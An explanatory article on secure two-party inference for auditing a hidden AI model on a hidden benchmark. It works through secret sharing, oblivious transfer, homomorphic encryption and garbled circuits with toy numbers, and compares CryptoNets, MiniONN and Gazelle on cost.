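# Two-party secure inference for auditing a secret AI model on secret test data

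## The audit problem and the cryptography it uses

Secure two-party inference is a family of cryptographic protocols for running a machine-learning model when one party holds the model, another holds the input, and neither will show the other what it has. Most of the research has a private customer in mind, for instance a patient who wants a diagnosis from a company's model without sending the company a scan. The protocols also suit an audit. There the party with the input is an auditor, perhaps a regulator or a prospective buyer, who wants to know how a model does on a test that its owner has not seen. The model owner will allow the test but will not give away the weights, the numbers that training produced. (Technical papers usually call the owner the server and the auditor the client.)

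An auditor might want to test a model with 7 billion parameters on a benchmark of 5,000 items, each a question with its correct answer, or label. The easy way is to send the questions through the owner's API, the interface other programs use to query the model. All 5,000 questions then reach the owner's machines in readable form, and the owner can train the next version on them, either deliberately or because nobody filtered them out of the logs. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran et al., 2024) cites a survey of published evaluations in which 42% of the papers may have exposed test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in this way, amounting to about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. These figures cover data sent under terms that did not rule out training, and they don't show how much of it OpenAI actually trained on.

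The auditor could instead ask for the weights and run the test on its own computers. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 14 gigabytes, which anyone can copy in minutes, and the owner has no technical way to recall a copy.

A leaked test can lose all its value. In *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation*, Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell (2018) prove that for any finite set of test items, some model answers every item correctly and gets everything else wrong. The usual statistical argument for trusting a test score assumes that the model does not depend on the test items, but an owner who has seen them can build a model that does. They cite Volkswagen, whose diesel engines ran cleaner under test conditions than on the road, and reports that Fiat's emission control switched off after 22 minutes of driving, when the German test lasted 20.

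### A referee, and how to do without one

A referee whom both sides trusted would solve the problem. The owner would give the referee the weights w, and the auditor would give the items x₁ to x₅₀₀₀ with their labels. The referee would run the model on each item, record 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, announce the output the parties had agreed on (say the average, which is the accuracy), and forget the rest.

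Secure two-party computation replaces the referee with an exchange of messages. Cryptographers call a protocol secure if each party could have produced a convincing imitation of everything it saw using only its own input and the agreed output. Each party then learns no more from the messages than it would have learned from the referee.

Buchsbaum and colleagues proposed scoring AI models this way in 2018. They compare it with two older ways to keep test-takers from seeing the questions in advance. An examiner can write a new test for every model, which is expensive when people have to label each item, or can give the test only on fixed days, as the US College Board did in 2017 when it tested 1.8 million students with seven test forms. Under their scheme, the test stays hidden during use, so it can be reused. The scheme also hides the model from the auditor, because a buyer with access to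 the model could choose questions it fails in order to push down the price.

Their experiment simulated a loan application, not an audit of a language model, using a lender's secret model of 32 small decision trees and a customer's 48 secret attributes. Three servers shared the computation under a protocol that stays secure as long as no more than one of them is corrupt. Applying the model took 15.4 seconds, nearly all of it spent on interaction between the servers, and each server exchanged about 125 megabytes with the others. The paper predicts that the time will grow linearly with the size of the model and of the data. If so, a model with billions of parameters would be far too slow to run with these tools, though possible in principle.

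They also saw that an owner who submits many models can learn about the test from the scores, even when the computation is secure. They therefore add random noise and release only "pass" or "fail". They prove that n items can then be used to test roughly n² models, even if the owner designs each model using the earlier verdicts. But the constants are so large that their formula requires about six million items to tell a model ten points above the pass mark from one ten points below it with 90% confidence. The formula gives no guarantee for a test of 5,000 items.

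### Arithmetic on hidden numbers

The simplest tool is additive secret sharing. In this example, all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits, so 107 counts as 7. Real protocols often use 64-bit numbers, which wrap around in the same way. To hide a weight of 7, the owner picks a random number, 58, keeps it, and sends the auditor 49. The two shares add up to 107, which counts as 7, but 49 alone could belong to any weight. The auditor likewise splits an input of 5, sending 81 to the owner and keeping 24.

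Addition now requires no communication. All sums here are modulo 100. The owner adds its shares, 58 and 81, to get 39, and the auditor adds 49 and 24 to get 73. These results sum to 12, which is 7 + 5.

Multiplication is harder, because the product of two sums contains cross terms that neither party can compute alone. The standard method uses a multiplication triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c. All three are split into shares beforehand, and nobody has seen their full values.

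| Hidden value | Owner's share | Auditor's share |
|---|---|---|
| w = 7 | 58 | 49 |
| x = 5 | 81 | 24 |
| a = 23 | 90 | 33 |
| b = 64 | 27 | 37 |
| c = ab = 72 | 62 | 10 |

Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of w, and the two publish the results, 68 and 16. The sum is d = w − a = 84. In the same way they publish e = x − b = 41. Neither number gives anything away, since a and b are random and the parties use them only once. And because w = d + a and x = e + b, the product is

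wx = c + d·b + e·a + d·e.

Every value on the right side of the equation is either public or split into shares. The owner computes 62 + 84·27 + 41·90 + 84·41 and keeps the last two digits, 64. The auditor leaves out the final term, which only one party should add, and computes 10 + 84·37 + 41·33, which ends in 71. The shares 64 and 71 add up to 135, and its last two digits, 35, are the correct result.

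A trusted dealer, a third party that must not collude with either side, can give the two parties the triples in advance. This is the usual example of preprocessing, work that the parties finish before anyone knows the test item so that the online phase is short. Without a dealer, the parties must make the triples themselves, using one of two further tools.

Oblivious transfer lets one party read one of the other party's two messages without revealing its choice or learning the unchosen message. In one common construction, the auditor sends two public keys, generated so that it can hold the private key to only one. The owner encrypts one message under each key and can't tell which message the auditor will decrypt. Suppose the owner holds 7 and the auditor holds a single secret bit. The owner draws a random number, 40, and offers the messages 40 and 47. The auditor takes 40 if its bit is 0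 and 47 if its bit is 1. The owner keeps 60, which stands for −40, so the two now hold shares of 7 times the bit. The auditor's 5 is 101 in binary, so three such transfers, with 7, 14 and 28, give shares of 7 × 5. The same procedure on random numbers yields triples. Public-key operations are slow, but a few hundred are enough to set up millions of transfers that need only fast, ordinary encryption.

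Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a toy version, every calculation keeps only the last three digits, and the auditor's secret key is 37. To encrypt 3, the auditor picks a random number, 412, and multiplies it by the key to get 244. The auditor then adds 300 to represent the 3, plus a small error of 2. The ciphertext is the pair (412, 546). With a random 95 and an error of −1, the number 1 becomes (95, 614). The owner, whose weights are 2 and 3, adds twice the first pair to three times the second and sends back (109, 934). The auditor multiplies 109 by the key to get 33, subtracts that from 934 to get 901, and rounds to the nearest hundred. The result, 900, represents 9, which equals 2·3 + 3·1. The owner never sees the 3 or the 1.

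This toy example is not secure, partly because its key is a single number, while real schemes use thousands. The auditor could also work out the weights from the returned 109, which is 2·412 + 3·95, so in a real protocol the owner adds a fresh encryption of zero with extra noise before replying. The errors also grow with every operation, until rounding gives the wrong answer. Multiplying a ciphertext by a known weight adds little error, but multiplying two ciphertexts adds far more, and reducing it afterwards is slow.

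Garbled circuits work on bits. One party, here the owner, writes the computation as a circuit of logic gates and draws two random keys for every wire, one standing for 0 and one for 1. For an AND gate, the keys for 0 and 1 might be 31 and 86 respectively on the owner's input wire, 52 and 17 on the auditor's, and 64 and 29 on the output. The owner encrypts the correct output key under each of the four pairs of input keys, shuffles the four rows and sends them to the auditor, along with the key for its own bit. The auditor gets the key for its bit by oblivious transfer. If the auditor holds 86 and 17, it can decrypt only one row, which contains 29. It doesn't know that 29 stands for 1, but it can use the key in the next gate. The owner waits until the end to reveal what the final keys stand for.

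All of these tools handle whole numbers, while neural networks use fractions. Protocols therefore store fractions as fixed-point numbers, so the auditor always scores a slightly rounded copy of the model the owner runs. With two decimal places, 0.75 becomes 75 and 1.20 becomes 120. Their product is 9,000, now with four decimal places, so the parties must cut off two digits to get back to 90, or 0.90. Without that step the numbers would soon overflow. To cut digits from shared values, the parties either run another small protocol or use an approximation that is sometimes off in the last digit. *Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing* (Xu, van der Maaten and Hannun, 2022), which uses secure computation to value training data before a sale, notes that engineers approximate fractions, comparisons and nonlinear functions case by case, trading precision against time and memory.

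### Why matrices are cheap and activations are dear

A neural network alternates between linear layers, which multiply the data by large matrices of weights, and activation functions, which apply a nonlinear operation to each number separately. The simplest activation function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. An ordinary computer spends nearly all its time on the matrix multiplications, whereas secure computation tends to spend most of its time on the activation functions.

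This is because additive shares can be added directly, but one share alone doesn't reveal the number's sign. Let the numbers from 50 to 99 stand for negatives, so that 97 means −3. The owner's share of 7 was 58. If the auditor's share were 39, the same 58 would be a share of −3, since 58 + 39 = 97. ReLU must keep 7 but replace −3 with 0, and the owner can't tell from 58 which number is shared. To compute the sign, the parties have to add the shares bit by bit, including carries, inside a garbled circuit or with a long series of oblivious transfers.

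A 7-billion-parameter model contains matrices of about 4,096 by 4,096. The triple trick works on whole matrices, and since the weights stay the same, the parties need to publish the masked matrix only once. After that, each new input requires them to send only its own 4,096 masked entries, about 65 kilobytes counting both directions with 64-bit numbers, to perform 16.8 million multiplications. Applying ReLU to the 4,096 results with garbled circuits takes around 190 AND gates per result (to add the shares, zero out the negatives and split the answer again). Efficient garbling needs 32 bytes per gate, so this step takes roughly 25 megabytes, nearly 400 times the traffic of the matrix product.

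The comparison somewhat understates the work that matrix multiplication requires, because it leaves out generating the triples. The parties can also send the garbled circuits ahead of time, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of data sent. Even so, the comparison explains why so much of the research focuses on activations. The problem is worse for language models, which use smoother activation functions than ReLU and a normalising step, softmax, that needs exponentials and a division.

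### Parties that cheat

Protocols differ in how they assume the parties will behave. Semi-honest security protects against a party that follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from what it receives, while malicious security protects against a party that may deviate from the protocol in any way.

Suppose the owner in the multiplication above publishes 69 instead of 68. Then d becomes 85, both parties continue as before, and the result is 40. The owner has in effect used a weight of 8 instead of 7 for this one item, and the auditor cannot tell. Protocols with malicious security attach a check value to every share, so that an altered number fails a later test and the honest party stops. The checks take time and add traffic. Buchsbaum and colleagues recommend malicious security wherever it is possible, while Rajore and colleagues observe that the most efficient systems typically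 assume semi-honest parties. That assumption may be good enough for a hospital and a software company with a contract between them, but it is a strange one for an audit, whose purpose is to avoid relying on the owner's word.

Even under malicious security, each party chooses its own input, so an owner can follow the protocol correctly using a model it has never sold. To tie the audit to a particular model, the owner has to publish a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights in advance, and then show that the weights used in the protocol match it.

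### What the guarantee leaves out

The protocol hides everything except the agreed output, so what leaks depends on the output the parties choose. An auditor who receives the model's answer to each item can, with enough answers, train an imitation of the model. An aggregate score reveals much less, though a series of scores can still expose the labels. Xu and colleagues let both parties see the result and accept this leak, but they point out that the parties can reduce it to a single bit by fixing a threshold beforehand. Multiple-choice questions work well with aggregate scoring because checking an answer against its label takes only one simple comparison. Free-form answers need a grader, which must either run inside the protocol, adding overhead, or be replaced by an auditor who reads the answers.

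Both parties normally know the model's architecture. They carry out the computation together, so each must know the number and width of the layers and the activation functions between them. Rajore and colleagues consider this a disadvantage compared with secure enclaves, isolated and encrypted parts of a computer that can also hide the architecture. Two-party computation offers little protection to an owner who mainly wants to keep the architecture secret.

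The owner also learns something about the test. In the setting of Xu and colleagues, both parties know the number of samples, their dimensions and the number of classes. For a language model, the equivalent information is the number of questions and the length of each. The auditor can hide the individual lengths by padding every question to the length of the longest, but this adds computation. Generating an answer also reveals its length, unless the parties fix that length in advance.

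None of this guarantees that the test is a good one. A secret benchmark may contain wrong labels or trick questions, and the model's owner can't easily object to a test they can't see. Buchsbaum and colleagues concede that a buyer can still write a hard test, but the buyer can't tailor it to the one model on offer. They leave for later work the question of how to make sure a hidden test is fair.

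### The assumptions underneath

The security of homomorphic encryption depends on the assumption that equations with small errors, like those in the toy example, are hard to solve. Cryptographers call this problem learning with errors and mostly use a structured version, Ring-LWE. Oblivious transfer depends on the same problem or on older public-key problems such as discrete logarithms, and garbled circuits depend on an ordinary cipher such as AES. If one of these assumptions fails in ten years, anyone who kept the messages, including the other party, may be able to recover weights or test items that are still worth hiding.

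The US National Security Agency has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that this collection is why the move to quantum-resistant methods has begun with key exchange, the step that protects the secrecy of a connection, and has been slower for digital signatures.

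On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies name no algorithm and are withholding their methods, so readers cannot tell from the announcement whether the weaknesses affect any particular form of oblivious transfer. The companies state that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards. Two days earlier, NIST (2026), which issues those standards, wrote that it remained confident in them after assessing research results reported by Anthropic.

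Anthropic had also released papers on lattices, the mathematics behind learning with errors, and the two companies describe the new weaknesses as unrelated to them. The lattice papers are more obviously relevant to secure inference than the new weaknesses are. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, examined them in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main result is a quantum algorithm that attacks structured lattices, including some versions of Ring-LWE, much faster than anyone had thought possible once the structures are large enough. Against the current standards, it would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the known attacks, which are already far from feasible. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on the mainstream lattice systems, although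 CIRG mentions separate recent work that slightly speeds up such attacks on structured lattices.

Those reassurances apply to the standards, whose algebraic structures have a degree (size) between 256 and 1,024, according to Ryan. Homomorphic encryption commonly uses degrees from 4,096 to 65,536, and the new attack's advantage grows with the degree. CIRG gives no estimate for that range. It advises engineers to build systems that let them replace a broken scheme quickly, which is sensible for future audits but doesn't protect an audit whose messages somebody has already stored.

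## How CryptoNets and MiniONN ran neural networks on hidden inputs

Homomorphic encryption suits the linear layers of a neural network, but it has no direct way to compute the activation functions between them. In the first attempt, in 2006, Barni, Orlandi and Piva left the activations to the input's owner. The input's owner encrypted the data, and the model's owner multiplied the ciphertexts by the weights. The input's owner then decrypted the result, applied the activation function and encrypted it again for the next layer. Liu, Juuti and colleagues describe this protocol in *Oblivious Neural Network Predictions via MiniONN transformations* and point out that the intermediate values reveal a great deal about the model. An auditor who sees a linear layer's inputs and outputs for enough test items can solve for its weights.

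Two systems prevented this leak in different ways. In CryptoNets (2016), nobody decrypts anything until the end. In MiniONN (Liu et al., 2017), the parties hold every intermediate value as shares. Later protocols have replaced both systems but still use their main ideas.

### Squaring in place of ReLU

*CryptoNets* (Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues, 2016) was designed for a cloud service, but the steps are the same in an audit. The auditor encrypts the test items under a key that it keeps and sends them to the owner. The owner runs the whole network on the ciphertexts and returns encrypted predictions, which only the auditor can decrypt. The owner learns neither the test items nor its model's predictions.

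The encryption allows additions and multiplications, so the owner can compute any polynomial. ReLU, which gives zero for every negative x and x for every positive x, isn't a polynomial, so CryptoNets replaces it with x². It also replaces max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, with an average, because finding a maximum requires comparisons, not just additions and multiplications.

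CryptoNets tests its method with a tiny network on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. A convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across the image, turns the 784 pixels into 845 numbers. The owner squares these, reduces them to 100 with a linear layer, squares again, and computes ten scores, one per digit. About 99% of the network's predictions are correct.

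Each of the two squarings multiplies a ciphertext by itself, which makes the errors grow quickly. In the toy encryption scheme of the previous section, a 3 with an error of 2 appeared as 302 once the auditor had removed the mask. If the scheme keeps as many digits as it needs, and we ignore the extra noise that real ciphertext multiplication adds, squaring 302 and dividing by 100 gives 912, which is 9 with an error of 12. Repeating both steps with 912 gives 8,317, which rounds to 83 instead of the correct answer, 81.

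Spacing the messages 10,000 apart instead of 100 would fix this example, but it requires larger ciphertexts, which slow every operation, including those in the early layers. The owner must therefore choose parameters for the full depth of the network in advance, and each added layer makes all the others slower.

The fixed-point numbers grow as well. Squaring 75, which stands for 0.75, twice gives 31,640,625, and the owner has no efficient way to cut off digits under encryption. Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues handled this by using remainders. The remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13 identify any whole number from 0 to 1,000, so the owner can run the network once for each divisor and the auditor can combine the results. Each extra divisor adds another run of the network.

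Deeper networks have a further problem, unrelated to encryption. Squaring has no upper limit, and repeating it can make values grow very quickly. For example, 1.5 squared ten times in a row exceeds 10¹⁸⁰. In *Sisyphus*, Garimella, Jha and Reagen (2021) tried to train networks that use only squaring. They first made each layer imitate the same layer of a trained ReLU network, then also rescaled the values before each squaring. The table gives the better of the two results. CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes.

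| Network and data | Accuracy with ReLU | Best accuracy with squaring |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers, MNIST | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| VGG11, 11 layers, CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 82.9% |
| ResNet18, 18 layers, CIFAR-10 | 93.2% | 83.6% |
| ResNet32, 32 layers, CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 56.9% |

The rescaling uses estimates of each layer's smallest and largest values. These estimates are slightly off at test time, and the error grows from layer to layer. Exact values would fix this, but finding them requires computing a maximum under encryption, and a party that could do that could also compute ReLU. Polynomials of much higher degree approximate ReLU closely enough for large image classifiers, but they require many more multiplications. *AESPA* (2022), which proposes a low-degree activation meant to preserve accuracy, found no earlier low-degree method that matched ReLU.

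Squaring has a more basic drawback for audits, because a company that sells a ReLU network would have to train a second network for the auditor to test, and the audit score would apply only to that second network. The two networks might behave alike on average but differ on the inputs the auditor cares about.

### Thousands of images in one ciphertext

A ciphertext in these schemes has thousands of slots, each holding a separate number, and one addition or multiplication acts on all the slots at once. CryptoNets uses one ciphertext per pixel position. The first ciphertext holds the top-left pixel of each of 4,096 images, the second holds the next pixel of each image, and so on for all 784 pixels. The owner can therefore multiply the top-left pixel of every image by a weight in one operation.

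A single image takes as long as a full batch, because the owner has to process all 784 ciphertexts even if only one slot in each is filled. Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues report about 59,000 predictions an hour on one PC, which works out to one batch every 250 seconds. Later papers give different times for a single CryptoNets request. *Low Latency Privacy Preserving Inference* (Brutzkus, Elisha and Gilad-Bachrach, 2018) gives 205 seconds, and Liu and colleagues give 297.5 seconds.

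Four or five minutes per answer is slow for a patient waiting for one diagnosis. Liu and colleagues also object that a batch has to come from a single client, since everything in it is encrypted under one key, and that this client must have a very large number of requests and be willing to wait. An auditor meets these conditions because it wrote or bought the whole test beforehand, holds the only key, and can wait until the end of the day for a score. A test of 5,000 MNIST-sized items fits into two batches and takes about ten minutes even at the slowest of these speeds.

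With batching, an auditor probing for a weakness can't choose each question based on the last answer. It can adapt its questions only between rounds of several thousand.

Brutzkus and colleagues later cut the time for one MNIST image to 2.2 seconds. A faster encryption library gave a speedup of 8.2 times, and a new layout gave a further 11.2 times. The new layout puts a whole image or layer into one ciphertext and adds up the slots by shifting them, so a weighted sum of 1,024 numbers needs one multiplication and ten shifts instead of 1,024 multiplications. But this is still only about 1,600 images an hour, so the older layout is much better for auditing this small network, despite its slower library.

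The older layout runs out of memory on bigger networks because every value inside the network needs its own ciphertext. According to Brutzkus and colleagues, an ordinary convolutional network for CIFAR-10 would need hundreds of gigabytes of memory. Their network used a few gigabytes, took just under 12 minutes per image, and reached 74.1% accuracy.

### The masked linear layer of MiniONN

Liu and colleagues wanted to run already trained networks without changing them. In their method, the parties hold each layer's input and output as additive shares. The owner knows its weights W, so only the auditor's input x needs a mask. This makes the linear layer simpler than the multiplication triple of the previous section, which hid both factors.

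In preprocessing, the auditor draws a random vector r. The owner encrypts its weights W under its own key and sends them to the auditor. The auditor multiplies the encrypted weights by r, subtracts another random vector v and returns the result. The owner decrypts it to get u = W·r − v. The owner's u and the auditor's v are now shares of W·r, since u + v = W·r. The auditor has seen only encrypted weights, and v hides W·r from the owner.

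Online, the auditor sends x − r. The owner computes W·(x − r) + u and the auditor keeps v. Together these make

W·(x − r) + u + v = W·x − W·r + W·r = W·x.

In this example, a layer's weight matrix has the rows (2, 3) and (1, −4), and we again keep only the last two digits of every number.

| Quantity | First entry | Second entry | Held by |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7 | 5 | auditor |
| r | 61 | 38 | auditor |
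| v | 80 | 25 | auditor |
| u = W·r − v | 56 | 84 | owner |
| x − r | 46 | 67 | owner, from the auditor |
| W·(x − r) + u | 49 | 62 | owner |

The first row of W·r is 2·61 + 3·38 = 236, which is 36 modulo 100, and subtracting 80 gives −44, which is 56 modulo 100. When the owner receives 46 and 67, it computes 2·46 + 3·67 + 56 = 349 and keeps 49 as its share. Adding the auditor's share, 80, gives 129, which reduces to 29, the same as 2·7 + 3·5. In the second row, the shares 62 and 25 add up to 87, which represents −13, the same as 7 − 4·5. If the layer has a bias (a constant added to each output), the owner adds it to its own share.

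In the online phase of this layer, the auditor sends one number per input, and the owner does roughly the arithmetic it would do on readable data. The auditor must prepare a fresh r for every item, because the owner could compute the difference between two inputs masked with the same r. The owner can send its encrypted weights once for the whole audit.

Packing speeds up the preprocessing too. Liu and colleagues compared MiniONN with SecureML, a slightly earlier system by Mohassel and Zhang, on a layer with 784 inputs and 128 outputs. MiniONN packs 4,096 numbers into each ciphertext, so it needs only 25 homomorphic multiplications for this layer, compared with 100,352 in SecureML. Preprocessing the small network that contains the layer took 0.9 seconds with MiniONN and 4.7 seconds with SecureML.

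MiniONN multiplies ciphertexts only by known numbers, and each layer starts from fresh encryptions, so errors don't build up across layers. *Nimbus* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also sends encrypted weights ahead of time and has the client do the multiplying, but for the much larger matrices of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models.

MiniONN and the original CryptoNets both used an encryption scheme called YASHE. In 2017, Kirchner and Fouque broke several proposed versions of it in *Revisiting Lattice Attacks on overstretched NTRU parameters*. They recovered a decryption key for an early version of CryptoNets in four hours. In an audit, that key would have decrypted the test items. They did not attack MiniONN, where a similar break would expose the owner's encrypted weights. Brutzkus and colleagues later used a scheme based on Ring-LWE, which doesn't have this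 weakness.

### The real activation, computed on shares

After the linear layer, the owner holds 49 and 62 and the auditor holds 80 and 25. The parties evaluate ReLU inside a garbled circuit. For the first entry, the owner puts in 49, and the auditor puts in 80 and a new random number, say 17. The circuit adds the shares to get 29, keeps 29 because it is positive, subtracts 17 and gives the owner 12. For the second entry, the circuit gets −13 and replaces it with 0. If the auditor's random number there is 90, the owner gets 10 and can't tell that ReLU produced a zero.

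The auditor already used the random numbers 17 and 90 as r when preparing the next layer. The owner therefore holds that layer's x − r and can immediately multiply it by the layer's weight matrix.

The same method handles most of the operations that neural networks used in 2017. A garbled circuit can compute a maximum, so the network can keep its max pooling layers. It can also drop surplus digits exactly, which keeps the numbers small. Liu and colleagues approximate smooth activations, such as the S-shaped sigmoid, with about a dozen connected straight lines. They tested this on a small language model with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, using the ordinary sigmoid in training and the straight lines only for prediction. The model's prediction error, measured by cross-entropy, rose from 4.74 to 4.76.

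The following times and traffic are for one prediction. Liu and colleagues took the CryptoNets figures from the earlier paper, so the hardware differs.

| System and network | Preprocessing | Online | Total traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoNets, MNIST, squaring | none | 297.5 s | 372 MB |
| MiniONN, same network | 0.88 s | 0.4 s | 48 MB |
| MiniONN, MNIST, ReLU | 3.58 s | 5.74 s | 658 MB |
| MiniONN, CIFAR-10, ReLU | 472 s | 72 s | 9.3 GB |
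| MiniONN, language model | 13.9 s | 4.39 s | 561 MB |

MiniONN is much more efficient on a single image, but CryptoNets is more efficient on an audit of 5,000 images with the squaring network. CryptoNets processes the images in two batches, which takes about ten minutes and 0.74 gigabytes. MiniONN processes them one at a time, which takes an hour and 47 minutes and up to 238 gigabytes. These totals include all preprocessing, because nobody in an audit is waiting for the answer on one particular image.

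Running a model with its ReLUs intact takes more time and traffic. MiniONN's ReLU network for MNIST is larger than its squaring network and takes 14 times as long online, but reaches 99.31% accuracy, compared with 98.95%. The CIFAR-10 network, which is 81.61% accurate, applies ReLU 173,056 times per image. Its online traffic averages about 36 kilobytes per ReLU, several times what the gate count in the previous section suggests, partly because the circuits also truncate numbers and the parties must transfer keys for the input bits. Garimella and colleagues report 17.5 kilobytes per ReLU for later systems. Running 5,000 CIFAR-10 images through MiniONN one at a time would take a month and as much as 46 terabytes of traffic. Liu and colleagues themselves consider this network too resource-intensive.

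MiniONN suggests using smaller networks. Cutting the activations in its MNIST network to a quarter reduces the online time from 5.74 seconds to 1.51 and lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point. This is reasonable advice for a company designing a new service, but an auditor who asks for a smaller model is again testing a substitute instead of the actual model.

MiniONN also returns more than an audit needs, because the auditor receives all ten raw scores for each image. Liu and colleagues leave out the network's usual last step, which turns the scores into probabilities, because it doesn't change which class ranks first. To slow down copying of the model, they propose that the server limit the number of requests, which is awkward when the owner has agreed to a test with thousands of items. One more garbled circuit could pick the highest score and release only the predicted class.

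### Interaction, retraining and depth

With CryptoNets, the auditor sends one message and receives one reply, so it could encrypt the test on a laptop, upload it and disconnect until the reply is ready. But the owner must retrain the model to use squaring as its activation function. The model must also stay shallow, because errors in the ciphertexts grow with each layer and the parties never decrypt along the way to clear them. Later systems that run language models entirely under encryption also need only one exchange, but they use a lot of computation to refresh the ciphertexts.

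MiniONN uses the existing trained model and has no fixed limit on depth, since another layer adds its own work without slowing down the other layers. But both parties have to stay online and exchange messages at every activation layer, and the auditor does a large share of the work.

With MiniONN, the auditor also learns the size of the convolution filters, as well as the layer sizes and activation functions that both parties normally know, as *GAZELLE* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018) points out. Liu and colleagues concede that CryptoNets can hide all of this. According to Brutzkus and colleagues, other researchers dispute that, because the auditor needs to know the encryption parameters, which depend on the network's structure.

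## How Gazelle and Delphi cut the waiting time

MiniONN took nine minutes to classify one small colour photograph. Gazelle, published a year later by Juvekar and colleagues, cut this to 13 seconds by making better use of homomorphic encryption. *Delphi* (Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, 2020) then moved almost all of the encryption into preprocessing, so that once a client has an input, it waits only for the work that depends on that input. Both systems are designed to shorten one customer's wait for one answer, but an auditor with 5,000 test items cares more about the total time for all of them.

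### Multiplying a matrix by an encrypted vector

CryptoNets filled the slots of each ciphertext with the same pixel from thousands of images. Gazelle, like the layout of Brutzkus and colleagues, fills them with values from a single image.

This makes matrix products awkward, because every output of a linear layer is a sum over all the inputs, but adding two ciphertexts only combines numbers in the same slot. If one ciphertext holds (3, 1, 2, 4), the owner can't add the 3 and the 1 until it shifts the contents. This shift is called a rotation, and rotating by one place gives (1, 2, 4, 3).

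Suppose the owner's weight matrix has the rows (2, 1, 5, 3), (1, 4, 2, 0), (3, 0, 1, 2) and (0, 6, 2, 1). The obvious method multiplies the encrypted vector by the first row, slot by slot. It then rotates the product by two places and adds it to itself, and rotates that sum by one place and adds it to itself, which puts the first output in the first slot. Repeating this for all four rows takes eight rotations and leaves the outputs in four separate ciphertexts. Packing them into one takes three more rotations and another round of multiplications, which makes the errors grow too much.

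Gazelle builds on Halevi and Shoup's method, which splits the matrix into diagonals. The main diagonal is (2, 4, 1, 1). The next diagonal starts at the second entry of the first row and wraps around at the edge, giving (1, 2, 2, 0). The owner multiplies each diagonal by a rotated copy of the encrypted vector.

| Rotation | Encrypted vector | Diagonal | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3, 1, 2, 4 | 2, 4, 1, 1 | 6, 4, 2, 4 |
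| 1 place | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 1, 2, 2, 0 | 1, 4, 8, 0 |
| 2 places | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 5, 0, 3, 6 | 10, 0, 9, 6 |
| 3 places | 4, 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 0, 2 | 12, 3, 0, 4 |
| Sum | | | 29, 11, 19, 14 |

The sum is the complete matrix product, already in one ciphertext. Computing it took three rotations, four multiplications and three additions. For a square matrix with n columns, the method needs n − 1 rotations.

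On the machine that Juvekar and colleagues used, an addition took 5 microseconds, a multiplication by known weights took 10 microseconds, and a rotation took 268 microseconds. The three rotations in the example would take 804 microseconds, and everything else would take 55 microseconds. The software stores a ciphertext as the values of a polynomial at many points, so additions and multiplications work point by point. Rotations are slower because the owner must convert the polynomial back to its coefficients, split them into smaller pieces to limit the error, and convert each piece to values at points again.

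Most of that conversion doesn't depend on how far the owner rotates. That part takes 231 microseconds, and each shift then takes only 35. In the diagonal method, all the rotations start from the same ciphertext, so the owner can do that part once and then make three shifts, for a total of 336 microseconds. The row-by-row method rotates a different product each time, so the owner has to repeat that part for every rotation.

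Gazelle saves further rotations when a layer has fewer outputs than inputs. With only the first two rows of the example, the owner lets the diagonals wrap around until they fill all four slots, which gives (2, 4, 5, 0) and (1, 2, 3, 1). Multiplying the first by the unrotated vector and the second by the vector rotated one place, then adding the products, gives (7, 8, 22, 3). Rotating this sum by two places and adding it to itself puts the right answers, 7 + 22 = 29 and 8 + 3 = 11, in the first two slots. This takes two rotations instead of three, and the saving is much larger at realistic sizes. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 128 outputs, the row-by-row method took 880 milliseconds, the plain diagonal method took 192 and this hybrid took 16.

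Convolutions work in a similar way. A 3 by 3 filter needs the image in nine positions, which takes eight rotations. Where the filter would extend past the edge of the image, the owner multiplies by zero, so the auditor doesn't have to add a border whose width would reveal the filter's size.

### Switching to garbled circuits and back

The owner holds an encrypted 29 that only the auditor can decrypt, and the next step is a ReLU. All arithmetic again keeps only the last two digits. The owner adds a random 44 under encryption and sends the result to the auditor, who decrypts 73. The two parties feed 73, 44 and a new random number, 85, into a garbled circuit. The circuit subtracts 44 to recover 29, keeps it because it is positive, adds 85 and gives the auditor 14. The owner's share is −85, or 15. For the next layer, the auditor encrypts 14 and the owner adds 15 to the ciphertext, which gives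 the owner an encrypted 29 again.

As in MiniONN, every linear layer starts from fresh encryptions, so Gazelle can use small ciphertexts with 2,048 slots however deep the network is.

The error inside a returned ciphertext depends on the model's weights, so an auditor who could read the error might learn something about the weights. The usual remedy is to hide the error by adding a much larger random one, which requires bigger ciphertexts. Gazelle instead finishes the decryption inside a garbled circuit, where the auditor never sees the error.

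### The same network as MiniONN

Juvekar and colleagues rebuilt MiniONN's CIFAR-10 network, with all its ReLUs, and ran it on two four-thread cloud machines in the same data centre. The MiniONN figures come from the earlier MiniONN paper, so they were measured on different hardware.

| One CIFAR-10 image | MiniONN | Gazelle | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing time | 472 s | 9.3 s | 51 times |
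| Online time | 72 s | 3.6 s | 20 times |
| Total time | 544 s | 12.9 s | 42 times |
| Preprocessing traffic | 3.0 GB | 0.94 GB | 3 times |
| Online traffic | 6.2 GB | 0.30 GB | 21 times |
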